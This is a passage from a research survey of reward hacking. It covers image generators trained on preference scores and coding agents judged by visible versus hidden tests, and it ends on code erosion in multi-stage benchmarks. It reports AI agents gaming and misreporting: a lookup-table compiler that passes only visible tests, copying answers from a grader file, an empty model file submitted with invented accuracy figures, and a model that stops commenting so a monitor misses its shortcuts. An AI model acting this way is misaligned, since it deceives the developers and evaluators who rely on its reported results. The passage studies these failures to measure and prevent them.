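where "edits" is the number of character changes needed to correct the text. A sign that should say OPEN but says OPFN earns 0.75. A correctly spelled sign earns 1, whatever the rest of the picture looks like. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained the same generator on text without a penalty and got noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while HPSv3, a newer preference score, fell from 9.70 to 8.11.

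Learned preference scores lead to different faults. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, another open generator, on the preference score HPS, its images had vivid, oversaturated colours. Using an object detector as the reward produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With every reward they tried, they also saw distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and separate things merged, such as a human body with a bear's head.

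To find out why the scores didn't prevent this, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such an artefact and one without. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The Aesthetic Score did so in only 84. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket.

After training on HPS, the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model rose from 0.355 to 0.452 on WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o judges the pictures, while that of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.547 to 0.475. The smaller model started much lower, so it may have had more to gain before the flaws in HPS mattered. GPT-4o, like HPS, is a model and could also have missed some artefacts.

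Checking images with several scorers gives little protection against reward hacking, because scorers trained on similar preferences can miss the same flaws. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using HPSv2 as the reward. The pictures became oversaturated, and their overall score for following prompts fell from 61.30 to 58.77 on the researchers' own benchmark. Yet scores from PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, which were not used in training, all rose slightly.

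### A generator that makes everything look alike

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of variety. They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1 as the reward, using several methods, including Flow-GRPO. They also tried a reward that combined HPS-v2.1 with CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt.

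Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for variety in people's faces, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. The prompts explicitly specify different things, so a generator that makes everything look alike is also failing to follow instructions. The table compares the original model, two Flow-GRPO runs and the researchers' own remedy, D²-Align. Higher scores are better except where noted.

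| Measure | Original | HPS only | HPS and CLIP | D²-Align, HPS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.060 | 6.450 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.744 | 1.771 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.950 | 4.969 |
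| DeQA (image quality) | 4.456 | 4.432 | 4.454 | 4.484 |
| Faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Artistic style | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Photographic tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

With HPS as the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised HPS by 18% but cut the coverage of artistic styles by three quarters. The generator drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept its usual style when a prompt asked for black and white. ImageReward and Q-Align still rose, and PickScore and DeQA barely changed, so a developer who checked only those four metrics would have seen almost no sign of these problems.

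Chen and colleagues also ran a user study, in which D²-Align had the best win rate. They designed the variety benchmark alongside D²-Align, so its lead on that benchmark is less persuasive than the decline under ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had already seen a similar collapse with PickScore as the reward. Without a penalty, the model produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise, although the image-quality scores did not fall.

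This happens partly because these scorers grade one picture at a time. A generator that makes the same attractive portrait a hundred times earns a high score each time. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this kind of reward hacking is unavoidable when training only maximises the expected score, whereas the DRaFT paper had blamed deficiencies in the rewards.

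Suppose ten styles are equally good, but one scores 9.1 and the others 9.0. A generator gets the highest average score by using the 9.1 style every time. Even if people did like that style slightly more, a user who wanted ten different ideas would be worse off. A better scorer could catch a duplicated limb, but it can't preserve variety if it scores each picture separately.

A KL penalty limits this effect. He and colleagues use the exponential rule that Dandapanthula and colleagues applied to judge models. Here the optimisation pressure is 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. In the invented example, if the styles were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, a picture in the favoured style becomes e^(0.1/0.1), or 2.7, times as likely as one in another style. If β is 0.02, it becomes 148 times as likely.

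The severity of reward hacking can vary with one setting, the penalty weight. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes a version of the image generator SDXL with a weight of 250 as severely reward-hacked, one with 500 as moderately so, and one with 750 as mildly so. The signs were shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour.

### What the remedies cost

With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Liu and colleagues could match the reward of unpenalised training and keep the image quality, but only by training longer, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text it did behave like early stopping.

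When the number of training steps is fixed, the penalty lowers the reward. He and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models for 2,000 steps and got a GenEval score of 0.94 without the penalty and 0.81 with it. The penalised model scored better on HPSv3 (10.17 against 6.91), but this comparison slightly overstates the penalty's benefit, because the penalised model had also gained less reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods at the same reward, and measures variety over 64 pictures per prompt.

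A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. He and colleagues trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, the unpenalised model 28%, a model with a weak penalty 27%, and a model with a strong penalty 9%. Optimising the object count had therefore damaged the pictures but also made the generator better at drawing a number of objects outside its training range.

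The paper's own method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other scores, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. It also moves the reference point for the penalty as training progresses and gives more credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised variety from 21.84 to 24.95, whereas unpenalised training lowered it to 15.6.

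HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27, so the method didn't fully preserve quality. He and colleagues also report improvements on the two scores that GARDO uses to choose which pictures to penalise, but these are weaker evidence than the HPSv3 result because those scores were not independent of training.

Combining several scores has mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' table, adding CLIP recovered most of the lost prompt accuracy but only about two thirds of the lost style coverage, and it reduced the gain in HPS. He and colleagues mixed the text reward with two appearance scores and found that this made the generator much slower at learning to write text.

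Hong and colleagues added a reward for avoiding artefacts. They took an existing vision-language model and used about 200 example pictures to automatically refine an instruction asking it to detect artefacts. The model scored the clean picture above the flawed one in 161 of their 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.475 to 0.661 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.653 to 0.582. Some of the earlier aesthetic gain had probably come from exaggerated colour.

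D²-Align is instead meant to correct the scorer's bias. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the HPS score of an overly glossy picture. To get a similar effect, they trained an adjustment to the scorer's numerical representation of the prompt, then trained the generator on the adjusted score. This adds a training stage, and the correction became reliable only after about 2,000 steps.

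Wang and colleagues blame the way Flow-GRPO calculates advantages. If two nearly identical pictures score 0.310 and 0.312, the average is 0.311 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. A trivial difference in scores can therefore influence training as much as a large one.

In *Pref-GRPO*, a judge model compares the pictures in a group two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised the prompt-following score from 61.30 to 69.46, compared with 63.62 for the best reward that graded pictures individually. Comparing pairs takes more computation, since a group of eight pictures contains 28 pairs.

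The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pairing, because the pairwise method also used a judge, UnifiedReward-Think, that none of the single-picture methods used. Pairing also can't remove a consistent bias. If a judge always slightly prefers the more saturated picture, that picture wins every comparison. He and colleagues also tested a change that needs less compute, no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Scores on measures other than the training reward then fell less, but most stayed below the original model's.

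### Video that hardly moves

A video can look good in every frame and still have unconvincing motion. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that existing rewards tend to favour sharp, stable pictures, which encourages generators to reduce motion. The rewards also often miss physical errors, such as feet that slide along the ground or objects that pass through each other. A generator can safely earn such a reward with a nearly still clip, which leaves little room for visible mistakes.

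*PhyMotion* (2026) describes a similar weakness in videos of people. To address it, the paper reconstructs a person's movement in three dimensions and scores the joints, balance and forces with a physics simulator. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) replaces a single overall score with six, including scores for the amount of movement and physical plausibility. Both are reasonable responses to the problem. However, the survey's account of it is a general judgement and doesn't measure how much motion a generator loses for a given gain in single-frame appeal.

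### Who judged the pictures

Most of the numbers in these experiments come from other scoring models, and the human checks are often small. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people judged pictures from 30 prompts without knowing which method had made them. The paper's own method received 51.4% of the preferences, and two rival methods 29.4% and 19.2%. The original generator was not among the choices, so the comparison doesn't show whether training improved on it. The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) also used 30 prompts, and the only judge was one of the researchers.

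None of these experiments followed designers or artists through a project. The scores and side-by-side choices measure how good the finished pictures look and how well they match a prompt, but not how many attempts a designer needs to get a usable picture, how much repair it takes, or whether a client accepts it. The variety tests come closest to measuring value in use, because a designer often needs several different options for the same brief. They can detect a lack of options, but they don't measure how it affects the designer's work.

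## Coding benchmarks that compare visible tests with hidden ones

Judging whether a picture is useful takes a designer with a real brief, but anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Researchers can therefore check a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, by comparing its program's scores on visible and hidden tests. A large difference means the visible score was misleading, but EleutherAI found that unintentional bugs can also cause one.

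### How SpecBench measures the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each task has a written specification, starter code, and on average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The agent can revise its program repeatedly, and the specification includes a warning that people will use the program in complex ways that combine its features. Each task has a reference program that passes every test, so a perfect score is possible.

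The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover selecting columns, joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may need all four in one query, such as one a manager would run to find which departments have more than ten employees.

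Agents often wrote separate code for each of these commands. Every command worked on its own, but the grouping code couldn't find the columns that a join had brought in from another table. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

### Near-perfect visible scores

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with several models. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its code and selected which version to continue from. Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search methods tested.

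The gap was larger on larger tasks, measured by the number of lines in the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. In the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in size. In the main text, the figure is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and only eight of the tasks are above 25,000 lines.

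The typical gap stayed above zero however long the search ran, and the worst gaps often grew. This is consistent with the earlier results on selection, where a more thorough search finds more of the scorer's mistakes. The search method also affected the results, but not consistently. Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE, which explores several branches and develops the most promising, but OpenCode had its largest gap with the same method.

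Zhao and colleagues work at the company Weco AI, and three of the four co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. They therefore have a stake in how these methods look, although the study's most embarrassing result involves AIDE.

### A compiler that only looked up answers

That result comes from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

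Codex may not have been able to write a real compiler that passed 97% of the tests, but earlier in the same run it had written a 7,900-line one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The compiler would have been more useful to a user, so this case fits the definition of reward hacking whatever Codex intended.

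Such cases are rare in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand, they attributed far more failures to features that didn't work together or to unusual inputs that the programs mishandled.

### What else can produce a gap

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, yet they say the agent in the database example was not deliberately gaming anything. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, but this gap may have arisen only because the agent lacked the skill to make the features work together.

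Limited skill alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose every feature an agent writes works on its own, and any two features work together 90% of the time. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs. If the pairs are independent, all six work with probability 0.9^6, or 53%. The agent would score 100% on visible tests of single features, leaving a gap of 47 points without any gaming of the tests. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap would also tend to grow with size.

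Zhao and colleagues ranked the models in SpecBench by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. All the models scored almost the same on the visible tests, but the weaker ones scored lower on the hidden tests and so had larger gaps. This fits both explanations, since weaker models may rely more on passing each test separately, or they may be worse at designing large programs.

One of their experiments helps to separate the two explanations. They made some tests of combined features visible and kept the hidden suite the same. If an agent has the skill but no reason to use it, this should close the gap. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if the visible tests were the problem, but the hidden suite has only 11 tests, so the agent passed only about three more. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely moved, which suggests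 that the agents found the combinations difficult. The effect of the visible tests therefore seems to depend on the task.

A gap can also appear when nobody has optimised for SpecBench's visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, and its developers checked it against GCC's test suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Its main fault was that it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two.

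Zhao and colleagues attribute this to optimising for the GCC suite, which checks only that valid programs run correctly. They may be right, but the developers may also have cared less about error messages than about running real programs. The hidden suite for the compiler task also does more than combine features, since 61 of its 299 tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid code.

A small gap can be misleading too. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work at all, and these had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests. Anyone comparing systems therefore needs both scores as well as the gap.

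### Looking for the exploits themselves

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by examining what an agent did. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as building a working copy of the chat program Slack. They ran each of 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task, making 1,300 runs in total. No combination completed the task in more than 30% of its runs.

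A language model then read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had done something that looked like the start of an exploit, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 meant that the submitted work deliberately bypassed the checks. By these standards, the agent attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted a bypass in 10.2% (132 runs).

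None of the 132 earned a passing grade, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. Desai and colleagues had checked each task for loopholes before accepting it, partly by having another agent try to cheat. They also restricted network access while some tasks ran. They warn that their audit can miss exploits that leave no trace, so the true rates may be higher and some exploits may have succeeded.

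GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, or one run. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had the gap of 43 to 48 points in SpecBench. The comparison is indirect because the models and tasks differ, but it is another reason to doubt that deliberate exploits explain most of SpecBench's gaps.

Desai and colleagues also sorted 526 failed runs from about half of the tasks by their main cause:

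| Main cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

The figure for reward hacking is probably too high as an estimate of how often it caused the failure. A run counts as reward hacking if it shows any sign of cheating, even if the agent also lacked the skill to finish the task honestly. For example, a run counts if the agent tries for hours, makes no progress and then looks for a loophole.

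The share of failures that involved reward hacking also depended on the software around the model. For GPT-5.5, it was 24% in OpenAI's Codex and 57% (24 of 42) in a simpler open-source agent program.

### Tasks that are impossible, and tasks that are not

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes another approach, ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues whose tests no honest program can pass. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests, so a lucky guess or an honest bug can't be mistaken for cheating. However, an agent may behave differently on tasks where honest work would succeed.

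Thaman's own benchmark covers that case. Its tasks have honest solutions, but also the kind of shortcuts that ordinary grading software leaves open. Thaman logged every command and file, then scored correctness and exploitation separately, so a correct answer could still count as an exploit.

In one task, the agent had to search a large log file for certain records. The honest solution took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, found one left there for the grading program, and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file and invented accuracy figures.

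The table shows six of the 13 models. The harder versions of the tasks require more honest work but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

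Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 often took shortcuts, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference between them. Skill does seem to affect how often a given model takes shortcuts, because all 13 models took more of them on the harder versions of the tasks. An agent may take a shortcut when honest work becomes too difficult, and then both a lack of skill and a flawed reward contribute to the failure.

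Closing the shortcuts gives further evidence that the agents often didn't need them. Thaman removed stray files, protected the grading program and checked intermediate steps. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% against 82.8%). If agents had often copied answers because they couldn't do the tasks, the share solved should have fallen further. The drop could not have been large, though, because only 6.5% of runs had involved an exploit.

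### Whether reinforcement learning is responsible

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and were first trained on the same text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Their exploit rates, 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, are the benchmark's most direct evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the first stage. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, or V3's examples of good answers may have taught it not to. OpenAI's reasoning models also exploited graders more than GPT-4o did, but the Claude 4.5 models, which were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, had the lowest rates.

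The sample is fairly small. The published margins of error are consistent with about 275 scored runs per model, with roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. Thaman also reports that the difference appears in all four kinds of task, with rates for V3 between 0.4% and 0.8%. These rates are hard to interpret, because if each kind of task made up a quarter of the runs, a single exploit would already give a rate of about 1.5%.

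### Training the same model with and without a penalty

A training experiment can change the reward and keep the starting model the same. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three attempts. The basic reward was 1 if the program passed the visible tests and 0 if it didn't. In other runs, they subtracted a penalty:

reward = visible pass − λ × suspicion

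Here suspicion is a monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The monitor uses the model's internal activity while the model writes the code to estimate whether it is taking a shortcut.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 60 new problems at regular intervals. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each program that passed the visible tests was a real attempt at solving the problem or just stored or special-cased the expected answers. They used 12 hidden test cases per problem to check whether the program was correct.

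| Training | Cheating, as a share of visible passes | Honest visible passes, as a share of attempts | Honest passes that also pass the hidden tests, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% | 3–6% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.5) | 81% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 2 or 10) | 1–5% | 27–32% | 16–17% |

Going by these figures, the models trained without a penalty passed the visible tests on roughly half of their attempts, and those trained with a strong penalty passed on about 30%. A developer who looked only at visible scores would have chosen the models trained without a penalty, even though the others wrote at least two and a half times as many correct programs. All the models had the same starting point, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. Rewarding visible passes without a penalty had led models away from honest solutions they were able to write.

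The weak penalty failed partly because a successful cheat still received a higher reward than a failed attempt. In those runs, the monitor's average suspicion score was 0.88 for successful cheats and 0.16 for failed attempts. With λ at 0.5, the reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56 for a cheat and −0.08 for a failed attempt. With the same suspicion scores and λ at 10, it would be −7.8 for a cheat and −1.6 for a failed attempt. An honest pass received a higher reward than either, but the model often couldn't produce one.

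The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary training because its prompt was unusual. Jiang and colleagues told the model that its only goal was to pass the visible tests, and that recognising the inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. When they removed this permission, the untrained model took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts instead of 22%. EleutherAI similarly had difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to learn exploits without asking for them.

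Permission made less difference when the model could edit the tests. When Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from that version of the prompt, the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, compared with 16.3% with the phrase. Nearly all of these shortcuts involved changing the test file, so the opportunity to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the wording.

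### What a gap misses and what it adds

Jiang and colleagues also counted shortcuts that failed. In one set of attempts where the model could edit the tests, it took a shortcut 2,478 times. Only 333 of these (13%) produced a program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In most of the others, the model still failed the visible tests. Comparing visible and hidden test scores would therefore understate how often a model tries to cheat.

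Honest work can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test results. Under a strong penalty, about 28% of attempts were honest programs that passed the visible tests, but roughly a third or more of these (9–12% of all attempts) then failed hidden cases. Depending on how a model behaves, comparing visible and hidden results can miss most of its attempts to cheat or mistake ordinary bugs for cheating.

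Using a monitor in training also gives the model another score to exploit, as Farquhar and colleagues warned. Jiang and colleagues tried penalising shortcuts with a monitor based only on the text of the finished files. The model had often mentioned its shortcuts in comments, and under the penalty it largely stopped writing comments. By step 240, 339 of 344 shortcuts in one sample received a suspicion score below 0.5, and cheating had risen again to 46% of passing programs. The monitor based on the model's internal activity still detected 96% of the shortcuts.

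Another penalty led some models to largely stop writing solutions. It used a monitor that read the model's internal activity as it replied "Yes" to a question about whether it had answered truthfully. In one set of runs, the monitor also penalised honest programs. By step 360, the cheating had stopped, but about 90% of attempts ended with an empty solution file and nearly all the useful work had gone. A version of the monitor trained on more complete labels did not cause the same decline.

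### Speed-ups that disappear in the full program

Tests of speed have the same weakness as tests of correctness. In an earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small routines that do the heavy calculation in AI training. The agent could see how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then measured whether a full training job ran faster with that kernel.

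In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own but the full job was no faster, or failed. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, 46.8% of solutions improved on a limited set of cases but not on the full set. For kernels, more optimisation widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

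Some of the shortcuts were useless to anyone training a model. Zhao and colleagues mention switching off the calculation of gradients, which training needs to update a model, and writing code that handles only a narrow range of input sizes. But a real improvement can also be too small to detect in the full job. If a kernel takes 5% of the running time, making it twice as fast shortens the job by only 2.5%, which small variations between runs could hide. The 73.8% therefore probably includes some real but unimportant improvements.

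The researchers also tried having the agent review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When it did so after every apparent improvement, the rate for kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but the rate on ALE-Bench rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. The agent's incentive had not changed, since the search still selected the versions with the best visible scores.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

All these comparisons rely on hidden tests or measurements, which can also be faulty. A hidden test may require behaviour that the specification leaves open, or have an incorrect expected answer. A program that meets the specification could then fail the test, and the gap between visible and hidden results would wrongly suggest that the agent had cheated.

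SpecBench's reference programs show that its tests can be passed, but not that every correct program would pass them, because whoever wrote a reference program may have misread the specification. SWE-Marathon has stronger safeguards. Desai and colleagues required each reference solution to pass and an agent that did nothing to fail. They also ran a few trial attempts on each task and read the records to check whether failures came from the agent or from unclear instructions, broken software or unreliable tests. SWE-Marathon cites Bercovich and colleagues, who found exploitable grading in over 15% of tasks across five benchmarks, so such checks seem necessary.

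A faulty visible test mismeasures a model, and training on it can also teach the model to cheat. Jiang and colleagues deliberately gave some problems visible tests that required a wrong answer, so that only a cheating program could pass and be rewarded. Adding these problems made little difference to training without a penalty, though. Cheating made up 82% of passes with them and 85% without them, so the model learned to cheat even when the visible tests were correct.

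Faulty hidden tests matter less when researchers use the same hidden suite to compare two programs, or two ways of training the same model, because bad tests would usually lower both scores. They could not easily explain why Codex's real compiler passed 43% of the hidden tests while its lookup table passed none, or why Qwen3-8B wrote so many more correct programs after training with a strong penalty. Mistakes in the tests have much more effect on the size of a single gap between visible and hidden scores. Hidden tests also check a program at only one moment, so even a gap of zero doesn't show whether the program will keep working after later changes or whether its maintainers would accept the code.

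## Experiments in which an agent must extend its own code

Programs that always produce the same output get the same score on hidden tests, but some are much harder to change than others. Suppose two programs search Python files for a phrase. One lists the supported languages in a single place, and the other hard-codes Python in twenty functions. Both pass every test when delivered. When the customer asks for JavaScript support, a programmer has to make one edit to the first program and twenty to the second, and any of those edits can break something that worked.

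However thorough the tests are, a score given at delivery is therefore a local signal, because it measures the software only at that moment. Researchers have to modify the software to find out whether it keeps working as it changes.

### A search tool built in five stages

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues first released *SlopCodeBench* in March 2026 and later revised it. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages called *checkpoints*, making 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own code. Every checkpoint is a new session, so the agent can't remember why it wrote the code as it did.

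The agent never sees the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose an internal design and then build on it.

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact phrase or a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code, using placeholders. The pattern `$X == $X`, for example, would find places where a program compares something with itself.
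4. Select particular parts of the code and fix the matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first checkpoint by treating every file as plain text and assuming that it contains Python. The assumption about Python forces a rewrite at the second checkpoint, and another at the fifth if the agent has hard-coded two more languages. Plain text search is no longer enough at the third checkpoint, because the tool must recognise the structure of the code. In one solution, the agent kept adding cases to the function that finds matches. By the fifth checkpoint, the function was 117 lines long and handled nearly every decision in the search.

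### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this kind of decay with *structural erosion*, which is based on *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" or loop adds 1. They give every function a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

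Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print the results | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Find the matches | 15 | 25 | 15 × 5 = 75 |

Only the last function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 75/100, or 0.75. If the agent handles the next requirement by adding five branches and 11 lines to that function, its mass becomes 20 × 6 = 120 and erosion rises to 120/145, or 0.83. If a programmer instead splits the original function into two with a complexity of 8 each, erosion falls to zero, although the two together contain the same 14 decisions.

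The second measure is *verbosity*:

verbosity = (lines that are duplicated or match a rule for wasteful code) / (all lines)

A line that is both duplicated and wasteful counts once. The paper describes 137 rules that flag habits such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once.

### More cost and less working code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best *strict* rate, meaning that it passed every test for a checkpoint and for all the checkpoints before it 14.8% of the time. Ignoring the tests from earlier checkpoints, its rate was 28.1%. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 67.3%. (The text credits Opus 4.5 with this figure, but the table of results gives it to Opus 4.6.)

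The strict pass rates are low partly by design, because the researchers dropped problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt. The rates also reflect failures that decay can't explain. In half of the problems, GPT-5.5 strictly passed no checkpoint, not even the first, when it had no earlier code to build on.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one case, Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of a shared function.

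From the start of a problem to the end, the average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2, and the share of checkpoints passing their core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But even a well-organised program takes longer to read as it grows, and the later requirements may be harder in themselves. Because the agents worked only from their own code, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the change came from bad structure.

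### How human repositories compare

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in their history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
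| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. However, the researchers based some of their rules for wasteful code on habits they had seen in agents, which biases the verbosity comparison against agents. Duplication can also be deliberate. The widely used Transformers library scores 0.451, mainly because its developers keep a separate file for each family of models.

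The growth rates are harder to compare because a checkpoint in the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while a human checkpoint is a randomly sampled change to a project that may be decades old. The measures in the last two rows of the table don't depend on the size of each step, and the difference in those rows is smaller, especially for verbosity.

### Asking for cleaner code

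The basic prompt told the agent to implement the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." An agent that neglected code structure was arguably following instructions, so Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions and heavy nesting, and the other asked for a plan before any code. The table shows the effect of the prompt that listed bad habits.

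| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, list of bad habits | Strict rate, basic prompt | Strict rate, list of bad habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

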